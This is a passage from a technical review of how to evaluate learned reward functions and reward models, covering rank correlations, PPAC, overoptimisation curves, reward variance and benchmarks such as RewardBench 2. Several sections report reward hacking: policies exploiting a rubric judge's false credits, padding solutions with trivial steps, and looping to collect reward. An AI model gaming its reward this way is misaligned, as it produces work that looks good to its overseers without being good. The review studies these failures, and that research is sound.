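On the other hand, 100 may be too optimistic, because the random subsets came from the same 400 comparisons used to test the coefficient's predictions. Suppose two agents are trained on different rewards, and each drives in a way that its own reward scores highly. If GPT-4.1 prefers the first agent, this comparison raises the first reward's coefficient and lowers the second's. The test then counts the same comparison as a successful prediction. A fairer test would predict the outcomes of one search using comparisons from the others.

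Collecting 100 comparisons with this system takes 50 training runs, which removes much of the benefit of a filter meant to save training. Ma and colleagues suggest starting with an existing set of preferences instead. That could work well in a game, where recordings of people and older agents are easy to obtain.

### Ranking 500 trajectories instead of training policies

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged EARS, a method for learning a reward without running anything in the environment, mainly by the coefficient. Language models first propose a few features that matter, such as infections and the strictness of lockdowns in a pandemic. The method then makes up pairs of outcomes, collects preferences between them and fits a weight to each feature. The researchers tested the resulting rewards in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin treatment and traffic.

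Besides the resources needed, they give three reasons for not training policies on these rewards. With episodes of up to 5,760 steps, finding the optimal policy for a reward is intractable, so a trained policy might not reflect the reward accurately. They also prefer a measure that tests how the reward ranks all the trajectories, whereas a trained policy tests only the ones the reward ranks highest. Finally, they say they aim to produce rewards that match the true one, which is not quite the same as producing rewards that train policies well.

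The coefficient measured how well the learned ranking of 500 trajectories (124,750 pairs) agreed with the true ranking. In one insulin task, EARS scored 0.85 when a language model labelled the preferences using a realistic description of the objectives. A reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27.

In a separate set of experiments, the preferences came from a simulated labeller that the researchers had fitted to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories they later used for evaluation. The coefficients from these experiments may therefore be too high, but the 0.85 above is unaffected.

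### Errors at the top of the ranking

The coefficient for the whole ranking weights a mistake at the top the same as one at the bottom, even though training pushes a policy toward whatever the reward scores highest. Ten trajectories make 45 pairs. If the reward swaps the best two and ranks the rest correctly, 44 pairs agree and one disagrees, so the coefficient is (44 − 1)/45 = 0.96. The table compares this with three other errors.

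| Error in the reward's ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Coefficient | Trajectory the reward ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best two swapped | 1 | 0.96 | Second best |
| Worst two swapped | 1 | 0.96 | Best |
| Worst moved to the top | 9 | 0.60 | Worst |
| Worst five reversed | 10 | 0.56 | Best |

Swapping the best two trajectories is harmless if both are nearly perfect, but not if the best is the only one in which the agent completes the task. The coefficient is the same in both cases because it ignores the size of the difference. The last two rows are more worrying, because the reward that puts the worst trajectory first has a higher coefficient than one that identifies the best five correctly.

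Adding more trajectories can make the problem harder to see. If a reward ranks the worst of n trajectories first and orders the rest correctly, its coefficient is 1 − 4/n, which is 0.992 for 500 trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that the coefficient is a strong measure when the trajectories are numerous and diverse enough, but their 500 trajectories came from checkpoints of a policy trained on the true reward. Such training does not push a policy toward behaviour that only a wrong reward would favour, so the 500 may contain few examples of it.

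Ma and colleagues saw a related problem when they adjusted the weights of two poor reward functions to match the outputs of their best one. The correlation became almost perfect, but after one of these adjustments, the newly trained agent finished in better positions and had more collisions than expected.

Errors lower in the ranking still matter because a new policy starts by behaving badly, as in McKinney and colleagues' relearning experiments. Muslimani and colleagues note that two rewards with the same optimal policy can rank mediocre behaviour differently, which matters if the agent's performance during training counts. An evaluator can keep the coefficient over the full ranking and also check the true ranks of the few trajectories that the learned reward ranks highest, which requires no new labels.

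### PPAC and its chain of policies

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, rank policies instead of individual trajectories. Their measure, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), starts with pairs of trajectories, one better and one worse, that share a starting state. They assume that all the better trajectories come from a single expert policy, which is optimal under the unknown true reward, and all the worse ones from another single policy.

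From the better trajectories, an algorithm estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then following the expert. The first policy in the chain imitates the worse trajectories. Each new policy shifts the previous one towards actions with a high Q:

new probability of a in s ∝ old probability × exp(Q(s, a)/α)

The constant α controls the size of the shift. The researchers prove that if the calculations are exact, each policy has a higher true return than the one before, and the chain ends at the expert. The evaluator therefore knows the correct order of the policies without knowing the true reward.

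In the maze, the expert goes straight to the blue room. From the hall, Q is 1 for the blue room and 0.81 for the yellow one. Suppose the first policy picks each room with equal probability and α is 0.1. The table shows the first three policies and their returns under the true reward and under the reward that was 0.2 too high.

| Policy | Probability of going to blue | True return | Return with 0.2 added |
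|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

To test a candidate reward, the evaluator runs every policy from each starting state in the data and averages each policy's returns under the candidate. PPAC is the Spearman rank correlation between the resulting order and the known order, averaged over the starting states. The reward that was 0.2 too high reverses the order in the maze, so it scores −1.

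Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on HalfCheetah and on DoorKey, a grid task where the agent must fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal. They used five rewards for each task. Two of these added a small or large bonus for an unrelated goal. In DoorKey, the unrelated goal was to visit a particular square.

| Reward | DoorKey, trajectory coefficient | DoorKey, PPAC | HalfCheetah, trajectory coefficient | HalfCheetah, PPAC |
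|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shaped | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small unrelated bonus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large unrelated bonus | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

PPAC gave different scores to rewards that the trajectory coefficient scored identically. It also rated the shaped reward as equivalent to the true one, whereas in HalfCheetah an estimated STARC distance put the shaped reward further from the true one than the small-bonus reward was.

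But the test of the trajectory coefficient was very coarse, because it only required ranking trajectories from a fully trained policy above those from a mediocre one. A ranking with many levels of quality, as Muslimani and colleagues recommend, might have separated the bonus rewards too. PPAC's real advantage is that it creates the intermediate levels without asking a person to rank them.

The researchers judged the measures by whether they ranked the rewards in the intended order of quality, not by the results of training policies on those rewards. If an agent trained with the small bonus still behaves well, which is possible, a score of 0.64 is too low. The constant reward is also a questionable case because its effect depends on its sign. In DoorKey, better policies finish sooner, so they collect less total reward from a positive constant and more from a negative one. A small penalty for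 every step is also a constant reward, but it could score close to 1 and train an agent to reach the goal quickly.

### When the expert is not optimal

In both tasks, the "expert" was an agent trained on the true reward, so PPAC's main assumption was nearly true by design. Human demonstrators are often less reliable. For example, a person might always take an eight-step route to a goal because they don't know about a five-step one, while the supposedly worse trajectories come from a policy that takes each route half the time. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on the last step, the true return is 0.66 for the short route and 0.48 for the long one.

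The average return of the policies in the chain falls from 0.57 to 0.48 as they move towards the long route, but PPAC still ranks the last policy as the best. The true reward therefore scores −1, while a reward that wrongly favours the long route scores 1. Even if the first policy is much worse than the expert, the chain ends at the expert's behaviour, so it can't test whether a reward ranks better behaviour above the expert's.

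Ordinary preference data also fits the assumption badly. People judge only the two trajectories in front of them, so the winner of one comparison can be worse than the loser of another. Treating all the winners as the work of one optimal expert mixes good and bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, with little data, errors in Q can break the guarantee that each policy improves on the last, and that a high score is informative only about the behaviour that the trajectories cover.

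PPAC avoids reinforcement learning, but the evaluator still has to train a chain of imitation policies and run them. HalfCheetah had 50 starting states and 20 policies, so running each policy even once from each state takes 1,000 episodes. The evaluator can reuse these episodes for any number of candidate rewards, because the chain doesn't depend on the candidates. On a physical robot, 1,000 episodes would take a long time, and somebody would have to restore each starting state for every policy.

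### What each new goal requires

These measures take little work when one goal has many candidate reward functions, because the candidates can all be tested on the same data. They save less work when one reward function serves many goals, because each goal needs its own ranking.

| Measure | Collected anew for each goal | Can be reused between goals |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory coefficient with a human ranking | A ranking of about 12 to 25 trajectories | The trajectories, if they include good and bad attempts at the new goal |
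| Trajectory coefficient with a true reward, as for EARS | The true reward, and usually a policy trained on it to supply good trajectories | The trajectories, under the same condition |
| Gran Turismo filter | About 100 comparisons | The recorded driving, with new labels |
| PPAC | Expert demonstrations, worse trajectories, Q, the chain of policies and their episodes | Worse trajectories, if they also suit the new goal |

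The music task has 2,401 songs, so ranking 12 trajectories per song would mean ranking 28,812 trajectories. At ten minutes per song, this would take about 400 hours. PPAC would need 2.4 million episodes at the HalfCheetah settings, plus expert performances of every song.

Sharing trajectories between goals reduces the work, because a failed attempt at one goal may be a success at another. An agent that walks into the yellow room provides a bad trajectory for the blue goal and a good one for the yellow goal. In a task with a few rooms, a single pool of recordings could cover every goal. A shared pool would be less useful for the songs, because a recording that is perfect for one song is a poor attempt at most of the others.

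## Why an accurate reward can still train a poor policy

A learned reward can do well on every direct measure described so far and still train a bad policy. Training pushes the policy toward the outputs with the highest scores, so it finds errors that are rare in a test set. The speed of training also depends on how far apart the scores are, which accuracy doesn't measure. Small errors can also add up over a long episode to more than the reward for reaching the goal.

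### How selection finds rare errors

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. It draws n outputs from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that 1% of a policy's outputs are bad but get the highest scores, and that the reward model ranks all the others perfectly. On random outputs, it looks about 99% accurate. But best-of-n keeps a bad output whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability

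1 − 0.99ⁿ

The table also shows the average true quality of the chosen output, assuming bad outputs have a quality of 0 and the others are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| n | Chance of keeping a bad output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.00 |

Quality rises at first because a small sample usually contains no bad outputs, but then it collapses. The reward model's score rises the whole time, so it doesn't show the collapse.

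Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Engineers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, with a strength λ. The best policy under this penalty gives each output a probability proportional to

old probability × exp(score/λ)

If the bad outputs score 1 and the rest score 0, training raises the share of bad outputs from 1% to 7% at λ = 0.5, to 60% at λ = 0.2 and to 99.6% at λ = 0.1. A test of the reward on the starting policy's outputs would include few bad ones, but the policy trained at λ = 0.1 produces almost nothing else.

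Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *Chasing the Tail* to work out which errors matter. If the scores of the starting policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then at λ = 0.1 the trained policy gives 63% of its probability to the top tenth of scores and less than 1% to the bottom half. A reward that reverses the order of the best half of the outputs and one that reverses the worst half both put 75% of pairs in the right order. With a correct reward, the trained policy's outputs beat the starting policy's 90% of the time. Reversing the worst half leaves this figure at 90%, but reversing the best half lowers it to 60%.

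Real reward models can be least accurate on strong responses, where accuracy matters most. Zhang and colleagues used rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks, as rewards. The rubrics agreed with a reference judge on 66.2% of response pairs from the starting policy, but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger model. Part of the drop occurred because ties counted as errors and two good answers often meet the same criteria. After they revised the rubrics using four pairs of excellent answers per prompt, accuracy on the stronger model's pairs rose to 49.2%. On medical questions, the trained policy's win rate against a strong opponent rose from 21.7% to 31.4%.

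### Overoptimisation curves since 2022

Overoptimisation is the point at which the true reward starts to fall as the learned reward rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used its judgements to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones.

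They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, which is the average of log(new probability/old probability) over the new policy's outputs. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for n = 100. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the results for each method and reward model. Under the first formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the damage. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance.

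If each score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall. It did fall in these curves, so the errors must have had some other pattern, such as a few bad outputs with very high scores.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

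√(min(log M, K))

By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%, and optimising beyond a KL divergence of about log M brings no further gain. The exact form is uncertain, because for the smallest reward model the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and plain log M explained 99.0%. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled outputs, and no policies were trained.

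*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) found the same rise and fall in reinforcement learning with rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the judge that supplied the reward during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the policy on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. On a science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises.

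*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) directly measured how training selects for a judge's errors. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and compared it with a panel of three stronger models. On the starting policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at the first check and 65% by the end of training. This rise shows that training increasingly exploited the judge's errors. The 10.3% is not comparable with these figures because it is a share of all criteria, not of new credits. With a better judge, which wrongly credited 4.8% of criteria at the start, the share of new credits that the panel unanimously rejected stayed between 15%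 and 21%.

Even when the policy was trained with the better judge, strong models grading without a rubric rated the untrained policy's answers above the trained policy's. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics mostly rewarded, but less accurate and less concise. Checking the judge against the same rubrics would not reveal this problem.

One remedy is to retrain the reward model on the new policy's outputs. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank with each round of retraining, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds.

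To detect errors that selection will expose, a direct measure has to record the true quality of the highest-scoring outputs. In the example with 1% bad outputs, labelling 50 random outputs has only a 39% chance of including a bad one. If the evaluator instead draws 100 outputs for each of 50 prompts and labels the top-scoring output for each prompt, about 32 of the 50 labelled outputs will be bad. This test still misses errors on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces. Reinforcement learning can reach those outputs because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced.

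### Why the size of the differences matters

Accuracy measures whether a reward model ranks outputs correctly, but not how far apart their scores are. Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO raise an output's probability in proportion to how far its reward is above the policy's average. Learning is therefore slow when rewards are nearly equal, as in the one-move version of the maze.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures the spread of a policy's rewards with the reward variance. For a prompt x, this is the average of

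(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²

over the outputs y that the policy writes, where r̄(x) is their average reward. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random outputs. Suppose a policy writes a good answer half the time, a mediocre one half the time, and an awful one almost never.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mediocre answer | 0.98 | −0.90 |
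| Awful answer | −1.00 | −0.80 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| **Reward variance** | 0.0001 | 0.90 |

Reward A is perfectly accurate, but it mostly separates the awful answer from the other two, and the policy hardly ever writes the awful answer. The good answer scores only 0.01 above the policy's average under reward A, but 0.95 above it under reward B. So the first update pushes towards the good answer 95 times harder under reward B, even though B ranks the other two answers wrongly. Rescaling both rewards to a common range would not help, because their ranges are already almost the same. An algorithm that divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation would remove the difference in this example.

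The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variances in the table differ by a factor of about 9,000, so the minimum time is about 21 times longer for reward A. When a policy computes its probabilities with a softmax, as language models do, low reward variance makes the gradient small. The proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly after a few updates and the policy stays in the flat region for a long time.

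To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several rewards, treating another reward model as the true reward. They varied how much of each learned reward's training data came from the policy itself. They also made an artificial reward by shrinking the differences between the true reward's values while keeping their order. The table shows three of the five learned rewards.

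| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward did worse than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. Across the five learned rewards and the compressed one, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of reward variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

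The negative correlation with accuracy is probably due in large part to the compressed reward, which was designed to have perfect accuracy and very low variance. The paper warns that the relationship depends on which reward models are compared. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

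Reward variance also depends on how often the policy writes each output. Suppose two answers to a question are equally excellent. One reward model gives 1 to the first answer and 0 to everything else, and another does the same for the second answer. A policy that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time has a reward variance of 0.09 under the first model and 0.0001 under the second. If the policy's probabilities for the two answers were reversed, the variances would be too. A benchmark that gives each reward model one score for all policies would not capture this difference.

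Experiments with four public reward models and language models from two families confirmed this. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between starting policies. High variance alone was not enough. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match.

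A direct evaluation must therefore measure both accuracy and the spread of rewards on outputs from the policy that will be trained. Measuring the spread requires several outputs per prompt and a common scale for all the candidate reward functions, but no labels.

### How small errors add up over long episodes

In a task with many steps, an error that looks negligible at each step can outweigh the goal. If the learned reward is wrong by at most ε on every step, it misjudges the return of any policy by at most

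ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Let ε be the largest error in the learned reward across all transitions, and γ the discount factor. The error can make a bad policy look better and a good one look worse, so the regret can reach 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 2, twice a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.999, it is 20. Unlike the limit for EPIC, this one needs no coverage constant, but an evaluator cannot determine ε from a sample because the largest error may lie outside it.

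Independent random errors would mostly cancel. If their standard deviation were the same ε and γ = 0.99, the typical total error would be ε/√(1 − γ²), or about 0.07. But a fixed reward function makes the same error each time the agent visits a state, so a policy can collect an overestimate repeatedly by returning to that state.

*Reasoning without Regret* (2025) works out when such a loop traps the agent. Staying forever in a region with a reward of r per step returns r/(1 − γ), so reaching the goal is better only if

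r < (1 − γ) × value of reaching the goal

If the goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.99, any reward above 0.01 that the agent can collect at every step makes looping forever worth more than reaching the goal. This limit is much stricter than in the hallway example, where the agent kept earning reward after it reached the room.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), an agent earned reward for creating dangerous situations around a simulated mobile robot, so that engineers could find the robot's weaknesses. The agent learned to repeat medium-risk situations in a loop instead of causing collisions. Ending such episodes early reduced the looping but did not eliminate it. The engineers then rewarded only the most dangerous moment of each episode instead of the sum over all moments, and found no more loops in their test runs. This solution suits tasks where one moment decides success.

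Averaging the rewards does not always help. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained language models with a reward that gave 60% of the weight to a verdict on the whole solution and 40% to the share of steps that a reward model judged correct. The models learned to split simple operations into many small steps. For example, a solution with three correct steps out of four gets 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 from the step share. Adding 16 trivial correct steps raises this to 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 without fixing the mistake. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a different way of combining step scores penalised longer solutions, and the model learned to do the opposite, writing everything as one very long step.

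Testing single states or steps cannot reveal these problems. A direct measure has to add up signed errors over complete episodes that are as long as those in training and include loops and padding. Absolute errors are less useful because they don't show whether the errors cancel. The evaluator can also search for sequences the agent can repeat and compare their average reward per step with the limit above.

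### When errors do no harm

A reward function can also be wrong almost everywhere without changing which policy is best. Suppose it is correct along the best route and never too high anywhere else. Any other policy's return under the learned reward is then no higher than its true return, which is no higher than the return of the best route. In a maze with 1,000 squares and a ten-square route, the reward could be too low on the other 990 squares and the best policy would stay the same. A policy trained from scratch might still have trouble finding the route, since it would get little useful feedback at first.

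Errors are also harmless if they do not change which output scores highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes, for example, that best-of-n selects the same outputs if the reward model adds a constant to every score.

Random errors in a grader that gives rewards of 1 or 0 mainly slow learning down. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this using

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

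If both error rates are 30%, J is 0.4. A correct answer then gets a reward 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, so training still moves towards correct answers. If J is 0, the policy learns nothing from the reward, and if J is negative, it learns the wrong answers. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), language models trained with 15% random errors solved 81.6% of test problems at their best, compared with 81.4% without errors. With 20% errors, the results were consistent with a loss of almost three percentage points.

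These results apply to errors that affect all wrong answers alike. A grader with a 5% false positive rate can still ruin a policy if the false positives are all for one recognisable kind of wrong answer, because the policy can learn to give that kind of answer every time.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, in policy-gradient training, a reward error on a very unlikely output has almost no effect for a limited time. For the effect to stay that small over longer training, the output must be exponentially less likely. An error that is harmless in a short run can therefore be disastrous in a long one, which fits the best-of-n example.

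They also prove that some errors help. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and 20%, and all the others have −1. The policy's average reward is −0.62. In a simple model where each answer has its own parameter, that parameter grows at a rate of

probability × (reward − average reward)

In a policy gradient update, each answer's parameter changes in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average reward. This product is 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best one, so the policy moves towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, only the best answer's parameter grows.

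Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for following either one sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one. In those cases, rewarding the model only for following both could teach it both. In other cases with a large difference in difficulty, the partial reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

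A measure that treats every error as equally bad will reject some rewards that train good policies. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model scores the worse output below the policy's average. Training would push the policy away from that output anyway. This version usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, though its correlation with them stayed below 0.4.

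## Accuracy benchmarks for language-model reward models

A reward model for text scores an answer y to a prompt x, so each prompt acts as a goal. There are far more possible prompts than songs or rooms, but developers train one policy on all of them together, so the number of training runs does not grow with the number of goals. They still need at least one run for each candidate reward model, and a run can take hundreds of GPU-hours. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) can score a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model in about eight minutes. Such accuracy scores predict the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well, but predict the results of training much less well.

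### Pairs and sets of four

The usual test item is a prompt with a better answer and a worse one. As in the robot tests, pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. In a best-of-four test, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model succeeds only if it gives the correct answer the highest score. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% for pairs. A reward model that ranked the correct answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, with independent errors, would succeed on 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the prompts.

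Both measures compare answers under the same goal, unlike goal retrieval accuracy. Neither accounts for how far apart the scores are, although that affects how fast a policy learns.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested accuracy in a setting where they knew the true reward. They trained ten reward models by fine-tuning copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open language model, on about 105,000 preferences, flipping a different share of the labels for each copy. Each reward model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as learned rewards, which made 90 combinations. They optimised a policy against each reward model using best-of-n sampling with n = 1,280 and, separately, PPO with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

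They measured each outcome as a share of the possible gain:

(true reward of the policy − true reward at the start) / (true reward of a policy optimised on the true reward − true reward at the start)

If optimising the true reward raises it by 2 points and optimising the learned reward raises the true reward by 1.5 points, the share is 0.75. The table shows how well accuracy on RewardBench, an older benchmark of answer pairs, predicted this share.

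| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate reward model | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row shows how well it works to pick the most accurate reward model. Each pick scores 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The average, 0.52, is about what second place every time would give.

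These conditions favoured accuracy, because the reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong. In a further best-of-n test, Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead, and the correlation was much lower. The correlations are also less certain than 90 combinations suggest, because there were only ten PPO policies. When they later reported results for several penalty strengths, the rank correlation without a penalty was 0.48 instead of 0.61.

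Another difficulty is that accuracy is symmetric. If two reward models agree on 80% of pairs, each is 80% accurate when the other is treated as the truth. The outcomes of optimisation, however, depended on which model was treated as the truth. The true reward hardly fell at any strength of selection when it came from the model trained without flipped labels, but it eventually fell for almost every learned reward when it came from the model trained on 15% flipped labels.

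Accuracy would be enough if the true reward and the errors were independent and normally distributed. Wen and colleagues calculated numerically how much of a gain in learned reward would then be real. Their equations also have an exact solution. If a is the pairwise accuracy, the real share of the gain is

sin²(π(a − ½))

This is 10% for an accuracy of 60%, 50% for an accuracy of 75% and 90% for an accuracy of 90%. Some best-of-n results clearly departed from this curve, so the errors had some other pattern. Two reward models can make the same number of mistakes while only one of them makes mistakes that a policy can exploit.

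### What made accuracy a better or worse guide

Collecting more answers per prompt made the benchmark slightly better at predicting PPO results. Accuracy had a rank correlation with those results of 0.64 with two answers per prompt and 0.67 with five, which make ten pairs. The best of the other ranking measures reached 0.69 with five answers. For a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt were generally better than more prompts. But ranking five answers takes more comparisons than ranking two. With the number of noisy comparisons fixed instead, extra answers still helped to predict best-of-n results but made no significant difference for PPO.

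The most useful test pairs for PPO compared one of the best answers with a middling one, while those for best-of-n compared a middling answer with a poor one. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO pushing the policy toward higher-ranked answers, where mistakes in ranking good answers start to matter.

GPT-4o reworded some of the test prompts or replaced them with others of the same type. As the share of reworded prompts grew, the rank correlation between accuracy and PPO results fell steadily, while the correlation with best-of-n results was less affected. Matching the type of prompt did not help predict PPO results. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths prompts, but only 0.15 with PPO results on them, compared with 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts.

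A likely reason is that PPO trains one network on all the prompts, so a bad reward on safety prompts can affect the maths answers. Best-of-n avoids this because it picks an answer to each prompt separately. The same confound arose in the robot and grid tasks where one policy served many goals. Because of it, accuracy on one type of prompt may be a weak predictor of how the trained policy will handle that type.

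### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues designed a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are questions that people had asked a chatbot and that no earlier benchmark had used. Many benchmarks instead take their prompts from the tests that researchers later use to judge the trained policy, which can make a benchmark look more predictive than it is.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to recognise |
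|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The answer without factual errors |
| Precise instructions | 160 | The answer that obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter u |
| Maths | 183 | The correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | The answer that correctly complies or refuses |
| Focus | 495 | The answer to the question asked, not to a similar one |
| Ties | 102 | Every correct answer, when there are several |

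The first five domains use sets of four. The last uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and it gets further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This is the only part of the benchmark that measures the size of score differences. The final score is the average over the six domains.

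That average can hide large weaknesses. The best reward model in the 2025 ranking scored 84.1 overall but 66.3 on precise instructions. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic scores, which emphasise a reward model's failures, predict training results better than averages do.

To check the benchmark against best-of-n, Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. They used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, then graded the selected answers. Across the reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87.

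The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The researchers chose it because stronger models got too many of their 16 answers right, leaving the reward models little to choose between. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to a policy whose answers vary a lot in quality. The scores of the 113 reward models also varied widely, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

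### Reward models from another lineage

The results after training were very different. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same Tulu model separately with each of 17 reward models, and averaged the scores over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. The table groups the reward models by how closely they matched the policy and its training prompts. Best-of-16 and PPO scores come from different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

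| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, same kind of prompts as in PPO | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, different prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

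In the first row, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points but the trained policies differ by only 1.2. Once a reward model of this kind is reasonably good, making it more accurate seems not to improve the policy further. One reason may be that the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs. A policy that peaked and then collapsed would look as good as one that stayed at its peak, so this comparison cannot show whether a policy can train longer against a more accurate reward model before collapsing.

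The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were also the best at picking from 16 answers, but training on the top one raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points (last row). Malik and colleagues attribute the small gain to lineage. Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from the base model Llama 3.1 8B, but different teams trained them further on different data. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

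A single correlation can hide all of this. The table shows correlations with the benchmark score that I calculated from the published results.

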